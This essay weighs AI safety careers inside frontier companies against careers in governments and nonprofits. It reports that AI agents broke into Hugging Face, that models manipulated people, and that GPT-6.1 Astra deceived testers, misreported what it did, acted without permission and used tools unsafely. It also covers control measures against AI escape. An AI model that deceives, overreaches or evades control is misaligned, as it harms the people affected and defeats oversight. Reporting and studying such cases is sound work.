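A company's researchers can make its models safer without telling anyone else how, but that doesn't make other companies' models safer. Outside researchers have no models of their own, so they usually have to share a result for it to be useful, and then every developer, regulator and university can use it. Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking whether a result could also help someone do harm.

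A company can have legitimate reasons for keeping safety work private. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, some of the information would help malicious people and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave this as a reason for admitting evaluators from METR, who can see more than the public and publish their own conclusions.

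The difference is one of degree, since companies also publish a good deal of safety research. They sometimes publish together, and Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists six briefs from January to July 2026, on subjects including incident reporting and whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning. Some outside work also stays unpublished. AISI gives much of its advice to governments in private, and evaluators with the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

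Wider sharing also has to make up for a lower chance of adoption at each company. As Nanda explained, an outsider's method has to get past many obstacles before a company builds it into a model. Suppose an insider has an 80% chance of getting a safeguard into her own company's model. An outsider who publishes an equally good safeguard would need a 16% chance at each of five companies to match her, if all five matter equally. That seems achievable for a method that needs few resources and works on any model, but much less achievable for one that engineers would have to rebuild for each company's software.

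### What a government body can do

Irving says that AISI's work is sometimes valuable because AISI is independent of the companies, and sometimes because it is part of a government. He told 80,000 Hours that being part of a government has three advantages. AISI is close to the national security services, whose knowledge is needed to understand some of the risks; it is close to policymakers; and governments sometimes listen only to other governments. When AISI took its own research to another country along with findings from METR or Apollo, officials there listened much more closely than they would have if the nonprofits had come alone. A researcher at AISI can therefore increase the impact of people who work elsewhere.

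Governments can also make expensive safety measures possible. Karnofsky concentrates on safeguards cheap enough for every company to copy, but Irving worries that the training methods that would keep a superintelligence safe may be slower and more expensive than unsafe ones. He suggests that developers might be able to use a method two to ten times slower during a temporary pause. A company in a close race could hardly choose such a method alone, but even a little government pressure on all the companies at once might be enough. A technical team that found the right method might therefore still need people outside the companies to make it possible to use.

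When he joined AISI, Irving argued that technical work close to policy had an even greater shortage of people, especially senior people, than the rest of safety research. He had asked many others about the move, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. In 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that many of the safety researchers at the companies are wrong to be there and should join governments. He said it would probably be bad if they all left, but the next one to leave would do more good in a government or a nonprofit. He thinks researchers resist this because each sees their own project as unique, and that they should instead see themselves as people with broad knowledge of AI safety, who could advise a government on many questions while the company found someone else to continue most of their work.

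Total numbers don't support this claim, because more safety people seem to work outside the companies than inside them, going by rough counts. The claim is more convincing for particular jobs. AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior researchers, so an experienced person might add a lot there. Irving's experience also comes from a well-funded institute whose government wanted its advice, and a job at its much weaker American counterpart may offer few of the same advantages.

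### Brundage's reasons for leaving OpenAI

Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI for more than six years. In his last role, as senior adviser for AGI readiness, he advised the executives and the board on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He left in October 2024 and explained why in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*.

Brundage had no time at OpenAI for several research topics he considered important, and he thought some of them would have more effect if he worked on them elsewhere. Publishing had also become difficult because OpenAI was so prominent and people examined its output from so many angles. He thinks a company may reasonably restrict what its staff publish, and he had helped write OpenAI's rules, but the constraints had become too much for him.

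Brundage also wanted to be less biased. It is hard to be impartial about colleagues one sees every day, and people have reason to doubt policy advice from someone whose employer stands to gain from it. He wanted to persuade governments that AI was advancing quickly and that they had to act sooner, a message people often dismiss as hype when it comes from the industry. Finally, he had already told OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought the company should do, and he could better help prepare the rest of the world from outside.

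These reasons apply most strongly to policy researchers, and Brundage didn't suggest that everyone should follow him. He still described OpenAI as one of the most impactful places most people could hope to work, particularly in safety and security. He also expected to lose some information about the newest systems, and his essay gives an example of how much that can matter. People inside the companies had increasingly realised that a model performs better if it uses more computing power while answering, and not only during training, but public research on the policy implications had barely begun. Brundage thought that enough information was public to justify urgency anyway.

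He later co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that wants outside auditors to inspect every frontier company. It launched in January 2026 with a paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), in which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define an audit as a rigorous check of a company's safety and security claims by a third party with secure access to private information. They say the audit should cover the products on sale and also how the company uses its models internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety. The paper sets out four levels of assurance, and the higher ones justify more confidence in an audit's findings. OpenAI's rivals would have had good reason to distrust such a plan if an OpenAI employee had written it.

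AVERI mostly designs methods and standards for others to use, although *The Launch of AVERI* also mentions plans for trial audits. Its staff helped write the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, which Brundage regards as an early "bronze standard" that needs a stricter successor. His colleague Sean McGregor developed BenchRisk, a method for grading tests of AI models. An auditor could use it to vouch for the quality of a company's private tests without revealing their contents.

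The idea has become much more popular since then. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. California's governor signed a law that month on standards for the organisations that would do such checks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Both came after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers that summer, and those break-ins probably did more to popularise the idea than any paper.

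Audits could still fail if the companies choose and pay their auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their packages of loans, and took their business elsewhere if a rating was too low. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl expects AI companies to shop around in the same way. No body audits the AI auditors yet, but Brundage proposes creating one as a remedy, modelled on the body the United States created for accounting firms after the Enron scandal.

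Brundage hopes AVERI will benefit from the practical experience he gained at OpenAI. Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined a government. Both men left with years of inside knowledge, so their careers are better evidence that experienced insiders should consider leaving than that newcomers should start outside.

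## The case that safety work inside a frontier company does harm

Irving thinks that many safety researchers at the frontier companies would do more good elsewhere. Some critics go further and think that safety staff inside the companies do harm, however sincere they are and however good their research is. They usually present this as a list of worries. Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

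1. Frontier companies are trying to build AI more capable than people, and they don't know how to make it safe.
2. Safety work inside a company makes its products more useful, or makes people trust it more.
3. Useful products and public trust bring in customers, money, recruits and political goodwill, so the company builds powerful systems sooner and its rivals hurry to keep up.
4. The time lost matters more than whatever the safety work achieves.
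5. So safety work inside a frontier company makes a catastrophe more likely.

The conclusion depends on factual claims, though nobody can directly compare the time lost with the safety gained. Some critics add the moral claim that people shouldn't join a project that may kill everyone, even if their own part does no harm. Evidence could refute the numbered argument without refuting the moral claim.

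### Whether the companies can make their systems safe

Remmelt Ellen takes the most pessimistic view in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. He thinks safety researchers in these companies can't catch up, because they are looking for general ways to contain a model while other engineers keep making it more complex and connecting it to more of the outside world. Less extreme critics think the problem may be solvable. But they think no company has a workable plan, and that one more researcher would hardly improve the odds when most of the company is working on capabilities. They add that if an employee does find something important, a contract may stop them from taking it elsewhere.

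Some people inside the companies agree with much of this. Carlsmith wrote that no company had an adequate plan, even as he was leaving to join Anthropic. Olson reports in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Other critics accuse Anthropic of planning to hand power to its AI systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, thinks this gives the company too much credit, and that "The Plan is No Plan". Amodei has replied to the accusations at length.

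Recent failures are also evidence for this case. Joe Benton, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), points to the hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to Anthropic models that manipulated people on the internet. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck.

This is good evidence that nobody today knows how to make superintelligence safe. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone will learn in time, and Irving, who doubts the companies' methods, still thinks they could work. Too much pessimism also makes the critics' case harder to make, because if the problem is as intractable as Ellen believes, alignment research at a nonprofit is wasted too, and only stopping the companies would help. If the problem is very hard but solvable, an extra researcher at a company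 has some value, and critics have to show that the harm is greater. The worry about contracts is real but limited, since the companies publish a good deal of their safety research.

### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the example both sides argue about most. A language model that has only learned to continue text may answer a question with more questions, because that is how some documents continue. To correct this, researchers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This training makes the language model easier to control and easier to sell.

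OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022 and which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended his work soon afterwards in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF mattered little to the companies' profits at that point and that others would have built it anyway. In the long dispute that followed in the comments, one critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

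Two earlier OpenAI models are close to an experiment. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that reviewers had rated highest, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with the full feedback method. Christiano said that side-by-side comparisons showed a real but modest improvement, and he thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have affected the public in much the same way. Another reader had tried small Turing tests on the older model, with poor results, and found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation on its release day. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the feedback method.

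The critic's other evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious in early 2023 for its hostility to users. One writer guessed that Microsoft had trained it with the next-best method after human feedback. If that guess is right, Sydney's failure suggests that the substitutes for human feedback weren't good enough to sell.

The two sides came closer to agreeing once they put numbers on the harm. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano could accept that, and thought such an increase might bring artificial general intelligence forward by a week or two. He thought not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic still expected more harm than Christiano did, partly because he thought this money went more directly towards general intelligence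 than most AI investment, and partly because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

With about 1,100 people working on safety, a loss of one to four weeks each comes to roughly 20 to 85 years of one person's time. That is a lot for a small research team to make up. But the estimate covers the whole ChatGPT release, and human feedback accounts for only part of the loss. The release may also have brought people into safety work. METR, Apollo Research and AISI all date from the following year.

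Christiano's other defence was that the technique was coming anyway, because the team that built ChatGPT worked under John Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning who would have tried this or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have held back if somebody had pressed the case against it. The two were making different assumptions about whether other safety researchers would also abstain. If only one abstains, the others probably build the technique anyway, but it might take considerably longer if they all abstain.

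Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on human feedback either achieved nothing for safety, because people would have developed the technique anyway, or sped up the industry, because they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and in a different way matters, and that any harm has to be compared with the benefit. His answer seems right, but it also supports the objection, because if having the technique early helped safety research, it helped the companies too.

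*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the London AI safety company Conjecture, disputes the idea that work does no harm if it would have happened anyway. Conjecture argued that few people worked at the cutting edge before ChatGPT and that they faced little market pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to an expert could easily go unused. It added that AI progress tends to be exponential for a time, so a small early push can make a catastrophe happen significantly sooner.

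The claim about exponential growth needs an extra assumption. Suppose AI capability, on some measure, doubles every year, and a discovery permanently raises it by 2%. Every later level then arrives about ten days sooner, whether the discovery comes this year or came five years ago, even though the gap in capability keeps widening. For much more time to be lost, the discovery would have to raise the growth rate itself, for example by setting off a race between companies. ChatGPT may have done that, which is why the critic's argument depends so much on the small chance of a much worse race.

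Conjecture makes a stronger argument when it warns that many small contributions add up. If a hundred researchers each bring forward the arrival of dangerous AI by one day, and each dismisses that day as trivial, together they bring it forward by more than three months.

### Which safety work speeds things up

Human feedback is probably an unusually bad case, since it improved the product so much. 80,000 Hours has the impression that training larger models on more data and with more computing power does most to bring powerful AI closer. Work on a model after its main training does less directly, although it improves products and so attracts investment. 80,000 Hours also says that jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk are less likely than most company jobs to speed up AI development, and that some might slow it down. It guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance, but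 notes that people disagree about which research has done so.

Security work is the easiest to defend. Making a model's weights harder to steal does little to make the model more capable, and 80,000 Hours thinks it is worth doing even at an irresponsible company. Tests for dangerous abilities are less clear-cut, because engineers can use them as training targets. Ellen worries that researchers who look for dangerous capabilities will give their colleagues ideas for building them. Interpretability could show engineers how to make models more efficient, though this is still mostly a worry about the future.

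Companies most readily adopt safeguards that are cheap and improve the product, and these are also the most likely to bring in customers and investment. Researchers inside these companies who choose projects likely to be adopted may therefore drift towards the ones that accelerate AI most. Those projects could still be worth doing, but adoption alone isn't evidence that they reduced the risk.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (the probability of a catastrophe), a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite argument. It argues that, without regulation, only cautious companies adopt new safeguards, which slow them down. Reckless companies ignore the safeguards, pull ahead, attract the investment and end up with the most capable models. The post concedes that its premise that safety slows a company down is perhaps its weakest.

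A safeguard can't mainly speed up and mainly slow down the same company, so a critic has to say which effect she expects from which kind of work. The post's argument also applies equally to a nonprofit that publishes its safeguards, since cautious companies would be the ones to use them. The argument therefore supports working on regulation, as the post recommends, but doesn't favor doing technical research outside the companies over doing it inside.

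### Safetywashing

Ellen's remaining charge is safetywashing. He argues that looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. A safety researcher could contribute to this without making any model more useful.

The harm with the best evidence is that a reputation for safety helps a company recruit people who then make its models more capable. Some of that evidence comes from people who favor safety work inside companies. Karnofsky says that many of Anthropic's best people joined because it makes sacrifices for safety, and he counts this as an advantage. Shaya Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) describes one example. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, largely because he believed that the world would be better off if the people developing advanced AI understood its risks. He first did reinforcement learning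 research on getting models to operate a computer, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He might otherwise have done similar work for a rival, and one career can't show how common this is.

The effect on investors is less clear. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering in history, and The Week's *Anthropic* reports a prediction that the company will spend it on computing power to reach self-improving AI before its rivals. But investors buy shares in fast-growing AI companies whether or not those companies have a reputation for caution. Caution can also lose a company business. The forum post on p(doom) cites the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which stops federal contractors from using its products.

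Ellen expects AI companies to lobby, like other technology companies, against any rules that would really restrict them. He offers this as a reasonable starting assumption and gives no evidence about particular laws. Zarkesh, who does not defend Anthropic's strategy, nevertheless credits the company with promoting regulation.

One more researcher adds very little to a company's image, but an organisation that recommends the company to thousands of readers might add more. A commenter on Ellen's post asked 80,000 Hours about this "halo effect". Ellen had complained that the 80,000 Hours job board described jobs such as prompt engineer and IT support at AI companies as "handpicked" for readers who wanted to tackle the world's most pressing problems. He thought many people would click through without seeing the warnings elsewhere on the site. 80,000 Hours removed one engineering job he had flagged.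 A staff member replied publicly that they disagreed with him about safety research, and that even a job outside safety could be the best step for some readers.

Carlsmith worried that joining Anthropic would signal more approval than he felt, and he published his long statement partly to correct that impression. He wrote that he is substantially more worried than the typical Anthropic employee about AI systems escaping human control, and that he thinks it plausible he would push harder for regulation. Most recruits publish no such statement, so outsiders know only that they joined.

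### Whether Anthropic does more good than harm

The argument is sharpest over Anthropic, because its founders justified the company by its effect on safety. Carlsmith views the company favourably after weighing the useful things it is unusually likely to do against its part in speeding up the race and releasing risky systems. He feels worse about the present situation when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he says he is less sure than he would like to be.

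Zarkesh left Anthropic in the summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with the company in it. He still believes the founders were sincere. He blames the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, because he thinks it gives altruistic people a reason to keep the company ahead, and then to compromise on safety when caution would mean losing the lead. He says the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

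*Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the letter, gives more of Zarkesh's reasoning. He thinks competition from Anthropic may have pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself, and may have helped Chinese developers, who can train their own models on a stronger model's answers. He cites Anthropic's changes to its promise to pause unilaterally under certain conditions as a sign that competition has weakened the company's principles. He also credits Anthropic with important alignment research, admitting outside evaluators, and delaying the training of its next model.

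Zarkesh saw the company from inside, but like Carlsmith, he can't observe what would have happened without it. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, it might have been more careful, or it might have had better models and less competition. Nobody has a method for choosing between these guesses. Zarkesh's account does show that a company can move far from its original strategy while its staff remain altruistic. Jacob Coxon, who resigned that September, likewise told readers that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety.

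The dispute rests on an argument about what rivals would do. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that slowing down self-improving AI would be good, but could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Olson calls this kind of reasoning circular and unfalsifiable. Carlsmith, who accepts a version of it, thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that somebody else may build it anyway.

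*A frontier AI company should shut down* replies that if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed and announced that its product might end the human race, governments would have to take notice, and other companies might start to believe that coordination was possible. The essay accepts that this probably wouldn't produce good regulation by itself, but argues that it has a better chance than racing ahead while doing some safety research. Alternatively, the company could stop building stronger models and spend all its money on safety and coordination until it ran out. One commenter doubted that the public would believe the announcement, except perhaps from OpenAI or Anthropic, and thought people would see any other company as a loss-making business with an elaborate excuse for closing.

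Carlsmith doesn't think Anthropic should close now, but he can imagine a time when it should drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He also thinks staff can promote restraint from inside, and some recent evidence supports this. On 2 December 2026, Amodei announced several steps to slow the development of Anthropic's next model for safety reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*. The article also describes Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", in which safety methods spread from the leading developer to the others. Zarkesh objects that Anthropic has alienated the people it hopes to influence, and he now thinks it is too pessimistic about its rivals' intentions. If he is right, talking to rivals more might reduce a company's need to beat them.

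### Whether to take part

Even if the critics are right that a company does more harm than good, it doesn't follow that each person in it does. Carlsmith reasoned this way about his own move. He knows safety researchers at institutions he thinks are much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he believes they are right to be there. A person who secures a reckless company's model weights has probably reduced the risk, whatever her colleagues are doing.

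A commenter on Ellen's post defended taking such jobs, arguing that if a safety-minded researcher turns one down, someone less skilled and less worried about safety will take it. The safetywashing would continue, slightly less effectively, and the company would have one fewer person arguing for caution. The commenter would extend this argument to jobs that make models more powerful.

This defence works only if the job itself reduces risk. 80,000 Hours has practical doubts about replaceability, and for harmful jobs it adds the common-sense moral view that people shouldn't do harmful work themselves, even if it would get done either way. Its rule of thumb is to avoid jobs that mainly bring powerful AI closer while nobody knows how to make it safe. But it allows exceptions, and acknowledges that some people would allow none.

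Some critics object to any safety work inside a frontier company because they think it makes the researcher complicit in building dangerous AI. They would still object even if training models with human feedback had sped up AI development by only a week. Carlsmith agrees with them that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and he supports efforts to prevent it. He disagrees with them about what a person may do while companies can still do so.

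Ellen also objects to treating the choice as an individual one. He compares it to joining a protest, which works better when many people turn up. He thinks that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending jobs at the companies and explained why, a whole community would see that the work needed restricting, and he would rather the companies had to hire less talented people. But Karnofsky expects that even a complete walkout would make things worse overall. No such walkout has happened, so neither prediction has been tested.

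## How much safety staff can change a company's decisions

Whether a walkout would help or hurt depends on how much safety staff achieve by staying. If they rarely change what their company does, it would be almost as careful without them, but if they often do, a boycott like the one Ellen wants would remove a valuable influence.

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, considers a deliberately bad case. The imagined company is rushing to build powerful AI, and only ten of its employees are really worried about misalignment, the danger that AI systems will act against their developers' intentions. The company occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously.

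### Ten people in a careless company

Shlegeris says a very careful developer might want less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% even if a system tries hard to get around the safeguards. He expects competition to stop most companies from meeting that standard. He expects some to be reasonable but rushed, and others, like the one with the ten worried employees, to be rushed and unreasonable. He thinks people in AI safety plan too much for a responsible company with a long lead. He finds it plausible that the leading company will be careless, and very likely that at least one will be if several are tied for the lead.

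The ten safety staff have some freedom, because a start-up often lets people do whatever they can get done. But they have little political capital, and they keep their jobs only as long as firing them is more trouble than leaving them alone. Anything they introduce must therefore use few resources and not make other people's work harder, or the company will undo it. They can make a measure as complicated as they like if they handle the complications themselves.

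Within those limits, they could gather evidence of danger to make their colleagues more concerned, add safety measures, or do research towards a model that people could trust with more of the work. Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk the company poses.

He also expects there to be many more worried people outside the company than inside it, so he wants outsiders to develop methods that the ten could use. If the careless company is clearly ahead, more responsible rivals should perhaps prioritize developing such methods over reducing the risk from their own models. If several companies are equally advanced, the ten should focus on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave research for the public to people elsewhere.

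Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, though his advice depends on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where he thinks many people will try to introduce reasonable safeguards anyway, so one more person adds much less.

### How much computing power they would get

Readers of *Ten people on the inside* disagreed about whether the ten could achieve even this much. They argued partly about computing power, which is a fairly good measure of influence because every team wants more and the company has to decide how to divide it.

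Ten safety researchers at a company with 1,000 researchers make up 1% of the total, so a simple guess gives them 1% of the computing power. Shlegeris sometimes imagines 3%. A commenter who had persuaded him to raise the figure explained that many of their requests would be obviously reasonable and useful for more than one purpose. For example, they might want to monitor how staff use the company's models, or train a model to give forecasts and advice.

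Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind also started from 1%, but he estimated that the true share would be about 0.3%. He reasoned that teams that make models more capable need more computing power per person than a safety team does. The company would also probably find the ten's work less useful than other researchers' work, since otherwise the others would already be doing it. Shah could imagine 1% for a very well-chosen group but saw no reason to expect such a group, and he thought ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't accomplish much.

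The estimates differ by a factor of ten, but Shah didn't think the difference mattered much, because a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%. His main objection was that almost anything useful disturbs other people's work. The systems that run a company's models are complicated, and engineers tend to get something just about working and then move on. Any later change might break it, so they want a benefit in return. Even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. In Shah's view, information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation with more than a thousand people.

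One reply was that Shah was relying too much on his experience at Google, whose systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mostly work on models used inside the company. Shah accepted that he might be generalising from Google, but he would still bet that more staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would agree with him than disagree. He conceded that the ten could probably review how colleagues had used the models after the fact, which would disrupt some people's work slightly.

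If Shah is right, the ten will regularly need busy colleagues to accept some inconvenience, so they can't succeed just by staying out of the way. They will need either the skill to persuade those colleagues or the support of a manager who can insist. The reply to Shah agreed that at least some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which is unusual among people in AI safety. Similarly, Neel Nanda says most of his team's influence at Google DeepMind comes through a few senior people whom decision-makers trust.

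The ten might also lose influence by using it. Other readers suggested that a careless company could decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble, and stop hiring them. It could also prevent the ten from publishing evidence of danger, or give its riskiest project to a small trusted group that doesn't include them.

### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

One reader thought a 3% share was implausibly generous, and probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team and then failed to provide. OpenAI announced that team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI cofounder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over the next four years.

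Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work and reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got close to that share. It received a much smaller allocation in the company's quarterly budget. When it asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published some research, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

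The promise could be read in very different ways. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. OpenAI had promised a share of the computing power it owned in 2023, so any fast growth would shrink the promise as a share of the total each year. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and doubled its total every year. Over four years it would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units to use for a year each. The promise would be worth 80 of those on the most generous reading and 20 if it meant 5% a year. Shlegeris's 3% of everything would come to 45, and Shah's 0.3% to 4.5.

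*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of a 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*, puts the team's actual share of computing power at 1 to 2%, often on the company's oldest hardware. The team had about 25 people at the end. At the same share per person, a group of ten would get 0.4 to 0.8%, which is closer to Shah's estimate than to Shlegeris's. The figure is secondhand and the comparison is rough. The ten in the careless company would also lack the public promise and the cofounder in charge that this team had.

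In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. OpenAI then disbanded the team, reassigned the remaining members, and made the team's work part of its wider research, as Goldman (2024) reported. In his public farewell, Leike told OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change the company's culture. By August about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024).

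One explanation is that the company's leaders cared more about products, as Leike said when he left. Another is that the team lost Sutskever's influence. In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, he voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team then found it harder to get computing power, because nobody else on it had enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. Both accounts could be true, since the team could have had too little computing power from the start and then found it even harder to get more without Sutskever.

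Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a disagreement over method, saying they wanted much more testing of the models the company was developing and less theoretical work on making future models safe. That could be their sincere view, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI made the promise a year earlier. Chips may also have been scarce for everyone, and Kahn gives no figures for how often other teams' requests were refused. His sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI didn't answer his questions.

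An earlier dispute at OpenAI shows that a leader's agreement may not be enough either. In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz retells *The New Yorker*'s account of the company's 2019 deal with Microsoft. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. His top demand was to keep a clause in OpenAI's charter that obliged the company to help a rival that was closer to building safe artificial general intelligence, if necessary by merging with it. Altman agreed. As the deal was about to close, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Amodei says he had to read it aloud before Altman stopped denying it was there. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Whatever Altman intended, Microsoft had an obvious interest in the provision, because a merger could have sent its money to a competitor.

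### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026 a much larger group of employees asked the US for a way to pace AI, and this time two of the companies agreed within a day. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 a day later (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). That is more than three times the number of safety staff that Glass.ai found at four frontier companies. Even allowing for undercounting and for signatories from other companies, many signatories probably don't work on safety.

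The letter warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The letter therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of controlling the pace, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now.

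Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI told CNN it agreed with potentially pacing AI development and hoped to contribute to government-led work. Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement on the need for such tools. Meta declined to comment, and Google didn't immediately reply. In a podcast interview the same day, Altman suggested that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adjust.

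It is hard to say whom the staff persuaded, though this looks like a success for them. Amodei signed the letter, along with several of Anthropic's other founders. So did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Anca Dragan, one of the senior people Nanda credits with getting safety work adopted at Google DeepMind. When a chief executive signs a letter and his company then endorses it, the endorsement is weak evidence that employees changed his mind. In June, Anthropic had already given qualified support to the idea of a slowdown.

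Other events besides the letter also helped. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and Altman said the incident had raised long-term questions about how companies should handle the rate of progress. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had recently called for an international body to set standards for new models, and Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive had backed him.

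Agreeing also required almost no sacrifice from the companies. The letter asked the government to act, and the tools it described would apply to every company, so none had to give up a lead. Its wording also made it easy to sign. Mowshowitz points out that people could support preparing for a slowdown without thinking it was time for one, and that "pacing" sounded milder than a pause or a shutdown.

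More than 1,100 people supported the letter, but the personal comments on it show that not all of them were demanding a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wanted companies to coordinate to slow it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes others who were much less sure. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped the rules wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he preferred planning ahead to panicking in a crisis.

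John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, valued the letter for creating common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. An executive who would like to slow down may keep quiet because she assumes that her staff and rivals disagree, and they may assume the same about her. A public list of signatories makes those assumptions harder to maintain. The list is also some evidence that Holden Karnofsky was too pessimistic about how many people in the industry take the danger seriously, although supporting an option to slow down is much easier than slowing down.

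Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped staff organise the letter, so outsiders deserve some of the credit for what looks like an employees' initiative.

The companies' leaders went further that autumn. In September, Anthropic's leadership urged AI companies to slow model development and Altman supported the idea, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. In December, Amodei announced steps to slow Anthropic's own next model. The letter may have made these moves easier, but more incidents had occurred by then, and nobody can separate their effects from the letter's.

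### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the decision first, and *The Free Press Journal* called it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

OpenAI had designed GPT-6.1 Astra to carry out complex tasks with less human help. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations.

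Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became hard, but that a model that keeps trying may also go beyond what the user has authorised. In Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Jain says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling the user what it had done.

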